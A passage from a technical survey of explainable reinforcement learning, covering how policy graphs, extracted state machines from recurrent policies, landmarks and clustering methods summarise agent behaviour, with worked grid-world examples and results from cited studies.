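With a threshold of 1, the algorithm does not split the group, and the damaged gripper disappears from the description of the node.

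This contradicts the way Topin and Veloso interpret the threshold. They write that importance is the expected change in value when a feature switches from 0 to 1, so that once the algorithm stops, no such switch should change the value by more than $\varepsilon$. But Zien and colleagues derive something else for binary features: the change in value over one standard deviation of the feature. That standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_0p_1}$, which is never more than 1/2 and is much smaller for rare features. The gap between the two averages can therefore be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p_0p_1}$ without causing a split:

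| Share of states with the feature | Largest gap that causes no split |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2ε |
| 10% | 3.3ε |
| 1% | 10.1ε |
| 0.1% | 31.6ε |

The top row accounts for the factory example, where holding item 3 saves exactly two steps. Even at its most sensitive, the algorithm does not detect a difference of twice the threshold.

Comparing the gap $|q_0 - q_1|$ with the threshold directly would separate the damaged gripper and split the "make 4" group correctly. But an average over very few states is unreliable, so the method would need a minimum number of examples before using a gap.

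Even the gap does not measure the effect of changing a feature, because features can be correlated. Suppose the recordings of the factory contain only two of the "make 4" states, one with no items and one with items 2 and 3. Items 2 and 3 then have the same importance, although only item 3 affects the agent's progress. If the algorithm splits by item 2, that useless item looks important in the graph, and a new state with item 3 alone would be put in the same node as the state with no items. Topin and Veloso attribute the errors in their feature test to the order of the algorithm's splits, and a wrong choice between correlated features is one way such errors can arise.

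### Same value, different future

States can also agree on both action and value while leading to different behaviour. For example, the warehouse robot might pick up parcels for two depots, one to the east and one equally far to the west. It picks up every parcel in the same way, then drives to the correct depot. The average value is the same for both destinations, so the destination has zero importance at any threshold. The spread of values is also zero, so checking it would not help. In the graph, picking up a parcel leads to driving east half the time and west half the time, as though the robot chose at random. Squares 1, 3 and 8 on the frozen lake have the same problem.

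The problem also occurs in graphs that are not meant for human readers. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with two merged states. *StructRL* (2026), which trains agents using graphs of recorded transitions, reports such a failure on a maze task. It distinguishes this failure from a gap in the recordings, where a route exists but the agent has never taken it.

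Topin and Veloso began with an ideal condition that would keep the two kinds of parcel apart, because the robot's second action differs between them. They lost this distinction when they replaced future actions with value. Partition refinement could recover it by splitting any finished group whose states lead to different groups. This separates parcels for the east from parcels for the west. It also splits the "make 4" group correctly without a threshold, and separates matching colours from mismatched ones, because only a mismatch leads to unloading.

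This extra step is simple in a task without randomness. When outcomes are random, it would need a tolerance, for the same reason that exact bisimulation does. The new groups might also lack short descriptions like "the colours differ". A group that depends on six features at once may need a long list of cases, but the reason for using binary features was to get readable descriptions.

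## State machines extracted from policies with memory (2018 to 2026)

The graphs so far grouped situations by what the agent could see or compute at the time. An agent that sees only part of its environment may also have to remember what it saw earlier, so it may act differently on the same view. Suppose a warehouse robot turns left or right at every junction, and one junction in ten has a light. After a green light, the robot turns left at every junction until it meets a red light, and then it turns right until the next green one. At an unlit junction, the camera image doesn't show which colour came last. If green and red are equally common, a graph that groups junctions by appearance gives each turn a 50% chance at an unlit junction, and its fidelity is about $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. Dividing the images into finer groups would not help. A clip that began after the last light would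 not show why the robot turned left.

### Moore machines

The robot has to remember only the colour of the last light. A *Moore machine* represents this with a finite set of memory states, each with its own action, and a table that gives the next memory state for each observation:

| Memory state | Action | Sees green | Sees red | Sees no light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | left | G | R | G |
| R | right | G | R | R |

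At each junction, the robot looks up its new memory state and takes that state's action. The machine predicts every turn. It is a policy graph whose nodes group histories instead of views. The node G, for example, stands for every history in which the last light was green.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning often keep their memory in a *recurrent neural network*, which carries a vector of numbers $h_t$ from one step to the next:

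$$h_t = \delta(h_{t-1}, f_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

Here $f_t$ is a list of features that the network computes from the current observation. The memory vector almost never takes exactly the same value twice, so to get a Moore machine we have to decide which vectors count as the same memory.

### Squeezing memory into codes

The best-known method comes from Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. It uses a *quantised bottleneck network*, which compresses a vector into a code made up of the values −1, 0 and 1 and then tries to reconstruct the vector from the code. The method has six steps:

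1. Run the trained policy, and record the memory vector and the features at every step.
2. Train one bottleneck network on the memory vectors and another on the features.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that memory and features have to pass through the codes.
4. If the policy now plays worse, train it further to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it again. Each distinct memory code becomes a state of the machine, each distinct feature code becomes an observation, and the recorded transitions fill in the table.
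6. Minimise the machine by merging states and observations wherever this preserves its behaviour.

The code value 0 needs some help. The usual function for squeezing numbers into the range from −1 to 1, tanh, is steep at zero, so a network in training has trouble staying there. Koul and colleagues use

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

which has a slope of $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$ at zero. After rounding, inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8 give the code 0, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh.

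A code with 64 units has $3^{64}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$, possible values, but an agent playing *Pong* used only 380 of them.

### Tests with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried tasks whose smallest machines they already knew. In one group, the agent has to name which of four hidden modes is active at every step. In *Amnesia*, the current observation reveals the mode. In *Blind*, the observations reveal nothing, and the agent has to count its way through a fixed sequence. *Tracker* requires both observation and counting. The method recovered the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 trials, with 4 states for Amnesia and 10 each for Blind and Tracker.

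In the remaining trial, the machine for Tracker was 98% accurate but had 50 states. The result was similar for a network that had learned to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. An 8-unit code gave a machine with 115 states and 96% accuracy, while a 16-unit code gave the correct four-state machine. Minimisation is exact, so like exact bisimulation it treats every small error in the codes as a real difference in behaviour. If a minimal machine is unexpectedly large, the cause may be errors in the codes, and the agent itself may be simple.

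### Six Atari games

For Atari, nobody knew the right answer. The agents had 32 memory units, and these are the results for one choice of code sizes:

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States before and after minimising | Observations before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380, 4 | 374, 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49, 33 | 1, 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1173, 13 | 1167, 79 |
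| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1898, 8 | 1874, 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1820 | 1335 | 1495, 8 | 1502, 29 |

The score in *Breakout* fell by almost half because the policy with codes never pressed the fire button, which the player must do to continue after clearing the first wall, and the game timed out. The bottleneck networks had reconstructed some rare parts of the game poorly, and the state machine had the same flaw. Matching scores are weaker evidence than fidelity, since two players can both win every point of *Pong* with different moves.

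The machines showed how the agents used memory. In *Freeway*, the agent always went up. In *Bowling*, the machine had only one observation, so it ignored the screen and played a fixed opening followed by a repeating loop. Koul and colleagues note that this is not obvious from watching the agent play. In *Pong*, each observation always led to the same state, whatever state the machine was in before, so the policy seemed to need no memory. But Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) object in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that although such a machine may reveal cycles, its states and observations are hard to interpret.

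### Two machines from one recording

The conclusion about *Pong* is also less secure than it looks. The table has 142,120 entries, one for each combination of 380 states and 374 observations. These versions of the games are deterministic, so the agent meets few of the combinations and most entries stay blank. The minimisation technique, from 1959, is meant for incomplete tables and can fill the blanks in whatever way merges the most states.

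Suppose an agent repeats a cycle of four steps, seeing A, B, C and D in turn and going left, right, left and right. If it has a separate memory state for each step, the recordings fill 4 of the 16 entries in its transition table. After merging the two "left" states and the two "right" states, we can complete the table in two ways. In one machine, the agent always goes left on A and C and right on B and D, so it needs no memory. In the other, it alternates between left and right whatever it sees. Both machines have two states and a fidelity of 100%. To find out which one describes the agent, someone would have to show the agent an observation out of order.

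### Why minimal machines mislead

Two of the three researchers behind the method later doubted the value of minimal machines for understanding an agent. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) starts from the machine before minimisation and simplifies only the drawing. A sequence of states without branches becomes a single arrow marked with the sequence's length. Parallel arrows merge, and loops that the agent goes round only once become part of the sequence. The remaining states are *decision points*, where the next state depends on the observation.

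The table compares these machines with their minimal versions. The counts include decision points before and after actual play. The "after pruning" column comes from a further test, described below.

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States in minimal machine | Decision points in minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
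| Boxing | 1097 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| MsPacman | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Space Invaders | 1914 | 35 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| CartPole | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 1389 | 249 | 230 | 19 | 19 |

In *Boxing*, the original machine moves through its states in a fixed sequence. The minimal machine appears to use the screen in all 14 of its states. Minimisation has merged moments from different parts of the sequence, so the machine now needs the observations to determine its position. In *MsPacman*, one state of the minimal machine covers the start of the game, a moment with a ghost close by, a moment with no threat, and the end of the game with little left to eat.

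Even with a complete table, minimisation can hide what a memory state is for. It merges two states if they produce the same action now and the same later actions for every possible sequence of observations. For example, a robot might stop in front of a lift until the doors open, and stop in front of a person until the person moves. In both cases it stands still until the path is clear and then drives on, so the minimal machine has one "stopped" state. The merged state predicts behaviour correctly, but the graph doesn't show whether the robot remembers that it is waiting for a person. To find out, a user would have to probe the network's activations.

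When the table has blanks, the prediction can be wrong. On the deterministic Atari games, the minimal machines scored the same as the originals. In *Lunar Lander*, which is random, the minimal machines scored 165 and 147, while the originals scored 180 and 205. Minimising a complete table can't change the score, apart from luck, so the spacecraft probably reached combinations missing from the recordings, where the filled-in entries were wrong.

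### Odd and even points in Pong

The simplified graph for *Pong* had one decision point, which the agent passed through once per round before entering one of three loops. To see what determined the choice, Danesh and colleagues compared pairs of screens that led to different loops and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the difference in their codes. The ball and the tips of the paddles contributed most. The agent had learned separate routines for odd and even rounds, in which the ball starts in very slightly different positions, although the pixel contributions alone suggest that it was tracking the ball to plan its shot.

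They then tested whether the choice mattered by using *functional pruning*, which removes the branches at a decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the agent down the most common branch instead. It restores the branch if the score falls by more than a set amount. Six of the seven Atari agents had branches they did not need, and the *Boxing* agent had none to remove. Every machine ended up as a fixed sequence of actions with no loss of score. In *Pong*, a single loop was enough to win every point, and the *MsPacman* agent gained 20 points in one trial. The result also held for agents trained with a stronger algorithm, including one that scored 390,000 in *Seaquest*, about 150 times as much as the first *Seaquest* agent.

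Pruning shows only that the agent's reactions to the screen were unnecessary for its score in that game, not that the original network ignored the screen. A deterministic game always allows a fixed sequence of actions that scores as well as any other policy. The original *Pong* network responds to the ball's position. The unpruned machine captures this response but the pruned one does not, so the pruned machine is an inaccurate summary of the original agent in this respect. The network and the pruned machine might play very differently if the ball started somewhere new.

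In control tasks with randomness, some branches remained, and their meaning was clearer. The *CartPole* agent, which balances a pole on a cart, mostly alternates between a "left" state and a "right" state, and leaves the "left" state when the pole's velocity crosses a threshold. The *Acrobot* agent swings a two-part pendulum upwards by reversing its push as each swing runs out of momentum. But when Danesh and colleagues tried randomised versions of the Atari games, different runs mostly produced different states, so there was little a graph could summarise. They suggest that the codes may be inadequate, or that the network may store many separate routines and pick the nearest one.

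### Filling the table or proving the machine

Some later methods deal with the blanks by choosing the inputs instead of relying on recordings. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) adapts the L* algorithm, which feeds chosen sequences to a network, builds a machine from the outputs, and revises it when a counterexample turns up. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) tries every possible input symbol from each memory vector of a network that has learned to track whether a count is odd or even. Trying every input is easy with two symbols but impractical in a video game, which has far too many possible screens.

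In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extract a state machine from a trained network and prove that the machine is correct for every valid input. Their networks read and write symbols on a grid and learn from recordings of an expert program's actions. The method links memory vectors within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, then merges groups until each symbol leads from a group to only one other. If it meets a contradiction, it halves $\varepsilon$ and starts again, so nobody has to pick the tolerance by hand. It leaves unrecorded transitions undefined.

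Papazov and colleagues took a network with 4,335 parameters and extracted a machine from it that can simulate any Turing machine (a simple model of a general-purpose computer). They also proved that other extracted machines add and multiply numbers of any length. This proof extends to the networks themselves only under the assumption that their memory never leaves the extracted graph, which the tests support.

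Papazov and colleagues also show why testing on short inputs is not enough. The expert program for adding binary numbers has 11 states. They built a 14-state machine that takes the same actions on every input of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. They prove that no general algorithm can determine how long the test inputs must be to rule out such machines.

### Larger tasks and larger networks

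In a quantised code, the number of possible memory states is the number of values per unit raised to the number of units (*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*, 2024), so eight three-valued units allow 6,561. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues let the user set the number of memory states directly. Their method also allows memory to change at random, which Koul's does not. It produces *Mealy machines*, in which the action depends on both the memory state and the current observation.

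Hudák and colleagues tested seven tasks with between 4,800 and 520,000 environment states, and three memory states were enough to keep most of the network's performance. On the largest task, flying a drone, the chance of success fell from 0.61 for the network to 0.58 for the machine. The 0.58 is exact, because a machine and a fully known task together form a Markov chain that software can analyse. A machine with three memory states can still be too large to read as a summary. One of the tasks has about 158,000 possible observations, so the machine's table has around 474,000 rows. When one policy had to work in many versions of a task, there was a growing gap between the network and its machine. The gap disappeared when the surrogate network was allowed continuous memory, so the restriction to a few memory states had caused it.

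An agent's memory may not always divide naturally into discrete states. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents that repeated the same maze or video-game level while keeping their memory between attempts. Once an agent had adapted, its memory vector settled into a closed loop and returned to it after small disturbances. Similar behaviours had loops of similar shapes. For such an agent, a drawing of the loop may summarise behaviour better than a state machine that divides the loop into discrete states.

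The largest network so far is FLOWER, a robot policy with 947 million parameters that acts on camera images and instructions in words. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) cluster its internal representations into symbols and extract a Mealy machine from the recorded runs. A separate recurrent network turns each history into a vector, and histories with similar vectors share a node. Ideally, two histories would share a node if the same behaviour followed from both, whatever the robot observed next. The nodes therefore reflect how the recurrent network represents the runs, which may differ from how FLOWER represents them.

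The machine also can't control the robot alone. It supplies a rough action, which another network corrects. Together they completed a fixed five-stage task 96.8% of the time, compared with 90.6% for FLOWER, so the result is an improved policy rather than a faithful copy. In a machine for inserting a peg, Pan and colleagues found an arrow back to an earlier phase, which the robot follows to retry after a failed insertion. In another, for stacking Lego bricks, the node for grasping a brick has two possible successors, depending on where the brick started. The correcting network chooses between them using the camera image.

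## Grouping by predicates, landmarks and paths (2020 to 2026)

State machines group histories, which matters when an agent's memory determines what it does. For agents that respond only to the current state, researchers since 2020 have grouped states by predicates that a person chooses, by the facts that hold at some point in every successful run, and by the routes the agent takes. These methods can produce quite different groups even for a simple policy.

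### Four rooms

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, compared groupings on a grid with four rooms. Here is a smaller version, with four squares in each room:

| A: right | B: right | C: right | D: goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: up | F | G | H: up |
| I: up | J | K | L: up |
| M (start): up or right | N: right | O: right | P: up |

The rooms are the four corners of the table. Walls separate them, with doorways between I and E, B and C, N and O, and L and H. From M, the agent goes up or right with equal probability. It then follows the outer edge to the goal, so every run takes six moves and the agent never enters F, G, J or K.

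If we group squares by action, "up" contains I, E, P, L and H, and "right" contains N, O, A, B and C. Each group has squares in all four rooms. Luss and colleagues found similar scattering when they grouped their own grid by action.

### Counting a graph from predicates

Suppose we describe each square by two predicates, "the way up is free" and "the way right is free". Both are true in M, I, E, N and O. Only the way right is free in A, B and C, and only the way up in P, L and H. To build the graph, we run the agent many times, replace each square with its predicates, and count:

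$$P(s',a \mid s) = \frac{\text{number of steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ by action } a}{\text{number of steps from } s}$$

| From | Next step |
|---|---|
| Both ways free | up 33% or right 33%, with both ways still free; up to "only right free" 17%; right to "only up free" 17% |
| Only right free | right, staying in the group 67%; right to the goal 33% |
| Only up free | up, staying in the group 67%; up to the goal 33% |

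The agent chooses a direction once, at M, and keeps going the same way until it reaches a corner. This graph wrongly shows it choosing again at every square where both ways are free, because the predicates describe the walls around the agent but not which route it is on.

Researchers in Barcelona have built graphs of this kind from Hayes and Shah's predicates. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) studied agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. They recorded 2,000 runs of each agent and used ten predicates, such as "the pole is falling to the left". People could judge whether the graph's explanations made sense, but not whether they were true of the agent. Climent and colleagues therefore used the graph to control the cart, choosing the agent's most common action in each node, and the pole often fell.

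They concluded that the trained agents could keep the pole at a stable tilt by using the cart's momentum, which none of the predicates expressed. After they added "stuck to the left" and "stuck to the right", the graph succeeded in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the original agents. (As printed, the new predicates are true only when a leaning pole has a rotational speed of exactly zero. This almost never happens, so the experiments probably used a looser definition.)

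A controller that chose at random between the network's action and the graph's at every step succeeded 72.95% of the time. When random actions replaced the graph's, success fell to 5.54%, so the graph's choices were compatible with the network's. The choices still differed, since the distances that the network and the graph moved the cart had a correlation of only 0.26.

### Estimating an intention

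A graph like this can show what an agent will do next, but not what goal its actions serve. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) try to identify that goal in *Intention-aware policy graphs*. They tested their method on *Overcooked-AI*, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also demonstrated pgeon, their software library for building policy graphs, on this game.

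The user first guesses a *desire*, which consists of a set of nodes and an action worth taking there, such as handing over soup at the service counter. The agent's *intention* in a node $s$ is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire $d$. In nodes where the agent cannot fulfil it immediately, this is

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{a,\,s'} P(s',a \mid s)\, I_d(s')$$

In the other nodes, the agent either takes the desired action, which counts as 1, or does something else and may fulfil the desire later. The algorithm starts from the nodes where the agent can fulfil the desire and passes probability backwards along the arrows until the amounts passed are negligible.

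Suppose we guess that the agent in the four rooms wants to take the upper route, so the desire is to go right where only the way right is free. The intention in that node is 1. The "both ways free" node leads there 17% of the time, so its intention starts at 0.17. It also leads back to itself 67% of the time, which raises its intention to 0.28, then 0.35, and eventually 0.5. The correct average is 0.5, but the true probability is 1 in squares I and E and 0 in N and O.

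To avoid attributing intentions on weak evidence, the user sets a threshold $C$. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues then calculate two scores:

$$\text{interpretability} = \sum_{s:\, I_d(s) \ge C} P(s), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_{s:\, I_d(s) \ge C} P(s)\, I_d(s)}{\sum_{s:\, I_d(s) \ge C} P(s)}$$

Interpretability is the share of time for which the method attributes the intention. Reliability is the average probability that the agent will then fulfil it. In the four rooms, a threshold of 0.4 gives 75% interpretability and 67% reliability, while a threshold of 0.6 gives 25% and 100%. If we kept all the squares separate, the higher threshold would give 42% interpretability and 100% reliability, because we could also attribute the intention in I and E.

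In one *Overcooked* kitchen, a trained agent had an intention 77% of the time (its interpretability) and fulfilled it with a probability of 91% (its reliability). In another kitchen, interpretability was only 15% for the agents that specialised in delivering soup, since they spent most of their time apparently idle. High reliability means little by itself, because an agent that acted at random also achieved it, but only in states that made up less than 0.1% of its time.

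Both scores come from the graph's own probabilities, so they can be wrong if the graph is. Plotting the intentions during an actual run is a better check. In one run, an agent had no attributed intention for about 80 steps, because both pots held soup and its partner had not passed it a plate. Later, while holding soup at the service counter, it kept trying to pick up an onion instead of delivering the soup. This state was not in the graph, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had never encountered it in training.

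### Choosing the predicates

More predicates usually make the agent's action easier to predict but its next node harder to predict. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measured both kinds of uncertainty in bits, for four sets of predicates. They also let each graph control the agent. These are the results for an agent in a kitchen where the cooks have to pass each other ingredients and plates:

| Predicates | Uncertainty about action | Uncertainty about next node | Change in score |
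|---|---|---|---|
| Own item, pots, directions to items | 1.70 | 0.48 | −107.99 |
| The same, plus partner's item | 1.57 | 0.68 | −107.99 |
| The same as the first, plus partner's position | 1.65 | 0.79 | +0.61 |
| All of these | 1.49 | 0.91 | +8.61 |

The original agent and its partner scored 107.99, while the first two graphs earned nothing. The graphs needed the partner's position to score. But if we had judged only by uncertainty about actions, we would have preferred the second set of predicates to the third.

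Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues explain the problem with a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent goes left on yellow, up on green, and in any direction except up on red. The reward is positive for going up on green and negative for going up on red. If a graph has only two nodes, it should keep green separate, because that is the only time the agent should go up. This leaves an average uncertainty of 1.15 bits about the action. Merging green with yellow leaves only 0.95 bits, because green is rare, but a controller that used this graph could no longer go up on green alone. (The paper's figures are lower but in the same order.)

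### Graphs of network controllers

*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to agents that use forecasts to control mobile networks. To keep the graphs small, SIA makes a separate one for each measurement. Each node gives the measurement's direction, level and forecast trend, for example "throughput has risen to a high level but will drop", so each graph has at most 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 nodes. But a decision that depends on two measurements together, such as a nearly empty buffer and falling throughput, may not be visible in either graph.

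SIA also draws policy graphs with actions as nodes. One of them exposed a flaw in an agent that chooses which users a base station serves. The agent's most common action, giving all resources to the users with the best signal, earned an average reward of 0.73, while giving them 85% earned 0.80. This comparison is misleading by itself because more than one group of users was present in only 17% of time steps, so the agent often had nobody else to serve. But when it did have a choice, it diverted resources from the best group 72% of the time, which caused interference. Jabbari and colleagues traced this to the reward's fairness term, which compared the total data each user had received, so a single decision barely affected it once the totals were large.

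They used a different method to find a flaw in a video-streaming agent. They calculated the *mutual information* between each input and the agent's actions, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The bandwidth inputs covered three past steps, the present and four future steps, whereas the throughput inputs covered seven past steps and the present. The agent had apparently learned to rely on similar positions in both lists, although those positions referred to different times. A redesigned agent with matching lists achieved a bitrate 9% higher than that of an agent without forecasts, while the flawed version's bitrate was only 1.8% higher. The redesign also added forecasts of throughput and delay and changed the forecasting model, so the matching lists may not explain the whole gain.

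### Facts that every successful run must satisfy

*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) summarises a policy by its *landmarks*. A landmark is a formula that is true at some point in every run that reaches the goal. The summary lists the landmarks in the order the agent reaches them.

In the four rooms, "in the top right room" is a landmark, but "in the top left room" isn't, because half the runs go through the bottom right room instead. "In the top left or bottom right room" is also a landmark, but TLdR's algorithm looks only for single facts. If the facts are the agent's room and square, the summary is that the agent starts in the bottom left room, enters the top right room and reaches the goal. This divides the run into two stages, the first of which includes all nine squares that the agent may visit before C or H.

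The algorithm turns the policy into a planning problem without chance. For each state the agent can reach, it creates one planning action that requires all the facts of that state and adds every fact that could become true at the next step. Facts never become false, so the planning problem allows every real route to the goal and possibly some impossible ones. Any fact that all these routes require is therefore also required on every real route. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that this method never reports a false landmark, though it can miss some. A larger version, with a separate planning action for each outcome, finds all the single-fact landmarks.

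They tested TLdR on standard planning problems. The table gives averages, and the last column counts facts that any successful policy would need:

| Problem | Reachable states | Policy landmarks | Task landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 104.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Elevator | 13.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Tyre changing | 13.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Triangular tyre changing | 3973 | 6.25 | 0 |

In one problem with exploding blocks, the landmarks reduced 362 states to a short diagram showing the order in which the policy achieved the parts of its goal.

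Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people think in landmarks. They described a policy for catching a flight or delivering a package, then asked participants to choose four of 13 facts for a summary. The 41 people who passed a comprehension check chose landmarks 76.2% of the time. Random choices would have given about 42%, since five or six of the facts were landmarks. This is good evidence that people regard landmarks as natural subgoals, but the study did not test whether reading a list of landmarks helps anyone understand a policy.

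Landmarks also leave out failures. On the frozen lake, every successful run passes through squares 4, 8, 9 and 14, in that order. The agent falls into a hole in 18% of runs, but the list of landmarks would be the same if it fell in 90%. A policy graph shows both the hole and how often the agent falls in.

The method works poorly when there is little randomness. If the agent in the four rooms always went up from M, every square on its route would be a landmark, and the summary would just repeat the route. For such tasks, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend showing the task's landmarks first.

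### Rooms and doorways

Luss and colleagues group states by how the policy connects them. They first find the most likely path between each pair of states and use these paths to give each state coordinates, so that well-connected states are close together. (This is a form of *spectral clustering*.) The algorithm then looks for the groups that minimise

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{s \in G_k}\Big(\lVert x_s - \mu_k\rVert^2 - \eta\, n_k(s)\Big)$$

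where $x_s$ is the point that represents state $s$, $\mu_k$ is the centre of group $G_k$, and $n_k(s)$ counts the most likely paths that leave the group through $s$. The first term is the one that k-means uses, and the second draws a state into a group if many of the group's paths go through it. The user sets the balance between them with $\eta$.

Within each group, the algorithm then picks *strategic states*, which lie on many of the paths out and are not closely connected to each other. On an 11-by-11 grid, it recovered the four rooms almost exactly and picked the doorways as strategic states. It might draw the boundaries elsewhere in a grid as small as ours, so we take the rooms as the groups. The most likely paths from M to E, A, B and C all go through I, and those to O, P, L and H go through N. If we leave out the goal, which is equally likely to be reached by either route, I and N each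 have a count of four and M has zero. I and N, the squares beside the doorways, are therefore the strategic states of the bottom left room.

The method needs paths between all pairs of states, so in larger games it is limited to states within six or eight moves of a starting point. Its explanations then cover only what the agent is about to do, not the whole policy.

Luss and colleagues tested it on two agents that played a small version of Pac-Man. One had learned to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. Participants saw either groups of states with their strategic states or the rules of a decision tree that groups states by action, and had to guess which agent was being explained. There were 32 responses after five apparent duplicates were removed. People guessed correctly more often with strategic states (p = 0.01). They answered "unclear" for less than 5% of these explanations, compared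 with more than 25% of those from the decision tree.

Luss and colleagues conjecture that their groups are more intuitive and that strategic states give people intermediate goals that are easy to follow. The study can't confirm this, because the two displays differed in more than the grouping. One showed complete game boards, including the strategic state, while the other showed a rule and separate maps of where Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill might be. A fairer test would have used the same display for both groupings.

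Fidelity gives the opposite ranking. Here are the scores for the four rooms when we predict the most common action in each group:

| Grouping | Groups, without the goal | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Action | M; I, E, P, L, H; N, O, A, B, C | 92% |
| Predicates | M, I, E, N, O; A, B, C; P, L, H | 75% |
| Rooms | M, I, N; E, A, B; O, P, L; C, H | 58% |
| Landmarks | M, I, N, E, A, B, O, P, L; C, H | 50% |

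Grouping by action fails only at M, where the agent chooses at random. But its graph has arrows in both directions between "up" and "right", as if the agent could keep switching, when it actually turns only once. The room graph shows the correct order of rooms and the correct 50% chance of each route, but not how the agent crosses a room. It is more useful for seeing where the agent is heading, while the action graph is better for predicting its next move.

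### Where training changed the agent

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, choose groups that show how an agent's movements changed during training. Their algorithm starts with all states in one group and repeatedly splits a group in two at some value of one variable, such as height. It chooses the split that makes the stages of training easiest to tell apart, as measured by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

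$$\mathrm{JSD} = H\Big(\sum_i \rho_i J_i\Big) - \sum_i \rho_i H(J_i)$$

Here $J_i$ gives the share of moves between each pair of groups at stage $i$, $\rho_i$ is the weight of that stage, and $H$ is entropy. The divergence is zero if the agent moves in the same way at every stage. Any split can be expected to raise it, so the algorithm applies a fixed penalty for each new group and stops when no split raises the divergence by more than the penalty.

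Suppose that at an earlier stage the agent in the four rooms always took the upper route. With equal weights, separating either the bottom row or the right-hand column from the rest of the grid gives a divergence of 0.14 bits, while splitting the grid along either wall gives only 0.06 bits. The first split therefore separates out squares that the agent rarely or never visited at that stage, and does not divide the grid by room.

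In an experiment, an agent learned over 750 runs to cross a maze with two horizontal walls. The algorithm found 12 groups of states and then, using the same measure, divided training into ten periods. Its first and third splits fell exactly on the walls, although it had not been given their locations. Getting past each wall was one of the main things the agent had to learn. The graphs also showed temporary problems, such as a period when the agent often became stuck below the upper wall.

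In a second experiment, a simulated spacecraft acted at random for 250 runs and then learned for another 250. All the boundaries between periods correctly fell in the second half. Eight of the eleven splits between states concerned horizontal position or speed, since gravity controlled most of the vertical movement throughout. This also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it relies on differences between stages. If an agent makes the same mistake from the first run to the last, the algorithm may not separate the states where it happens.

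## Adjustable policy graphs with labels in plain language (2022 to 2023)

With most of the graphs so far, a reader who finds one too coarse or too crowded has to change a setting and build another. The reader often has to work out what the nodes mean, too. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022), short for "comprehensible abstract policy summaries", gives each node a short English label and lets the user move down a tree to split nodes or up it to merge them.

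### A small sample and a tree of boxes

CAPS needs fewer than 500 time steps, which may come from several runs. For each step it records the state, the action, the next state, the agent's estimate of the state's value, and the entropy of the policy in that state. The entropy is zero if the policy always chooses the same action there and 1 bit if it chooses between two actions with equal probability.

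This sample takes very little computation compared with the 120,000 states used for the Atari graphs, but it can miss rare events. The example command for one task in McCalmon and colleagues' published code uses three runs. A fault that affects one run in ten would be absent from all three with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%. The percentages on the arrows are also rough. If 500 steps are spread over 20 nodes, each node has about 25, and an arrow marked 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

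To group the states, CAPS uses an older algorithm called CLTree, which turns clustering into a classification problem. It scatters artificial points evenly over the space and trains a decision tree to separate them from the real ones, as *Interpretable Clustering using Unsupervised Binary Trees* (2011) explains. Suppose ten real points lie on a line from 0 to 10, six of them between 0 and 2 and four between 7 and 9. We add one artificial point in the middle of each unit. The tree can cut the line at 2, then at 7, then at 9:

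| Region | Real points | Artificial points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 to 7 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 to 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | 1 |

The clusters are the regions where real points outnumber artificial ones. According to *FIND IT*, the tree usually ends up with too many regions, so CLTree prunes and merges them. CAPS lets the user decide how far to prune. If we keep only the first cut, the groups are 0 to 2 and 2 to 10. Keeping the next level of cuts splits the second group and leaves the first unchanged. With k-means, asking for one more cluster can rearrange all of them, so the reader has to interpret them again.

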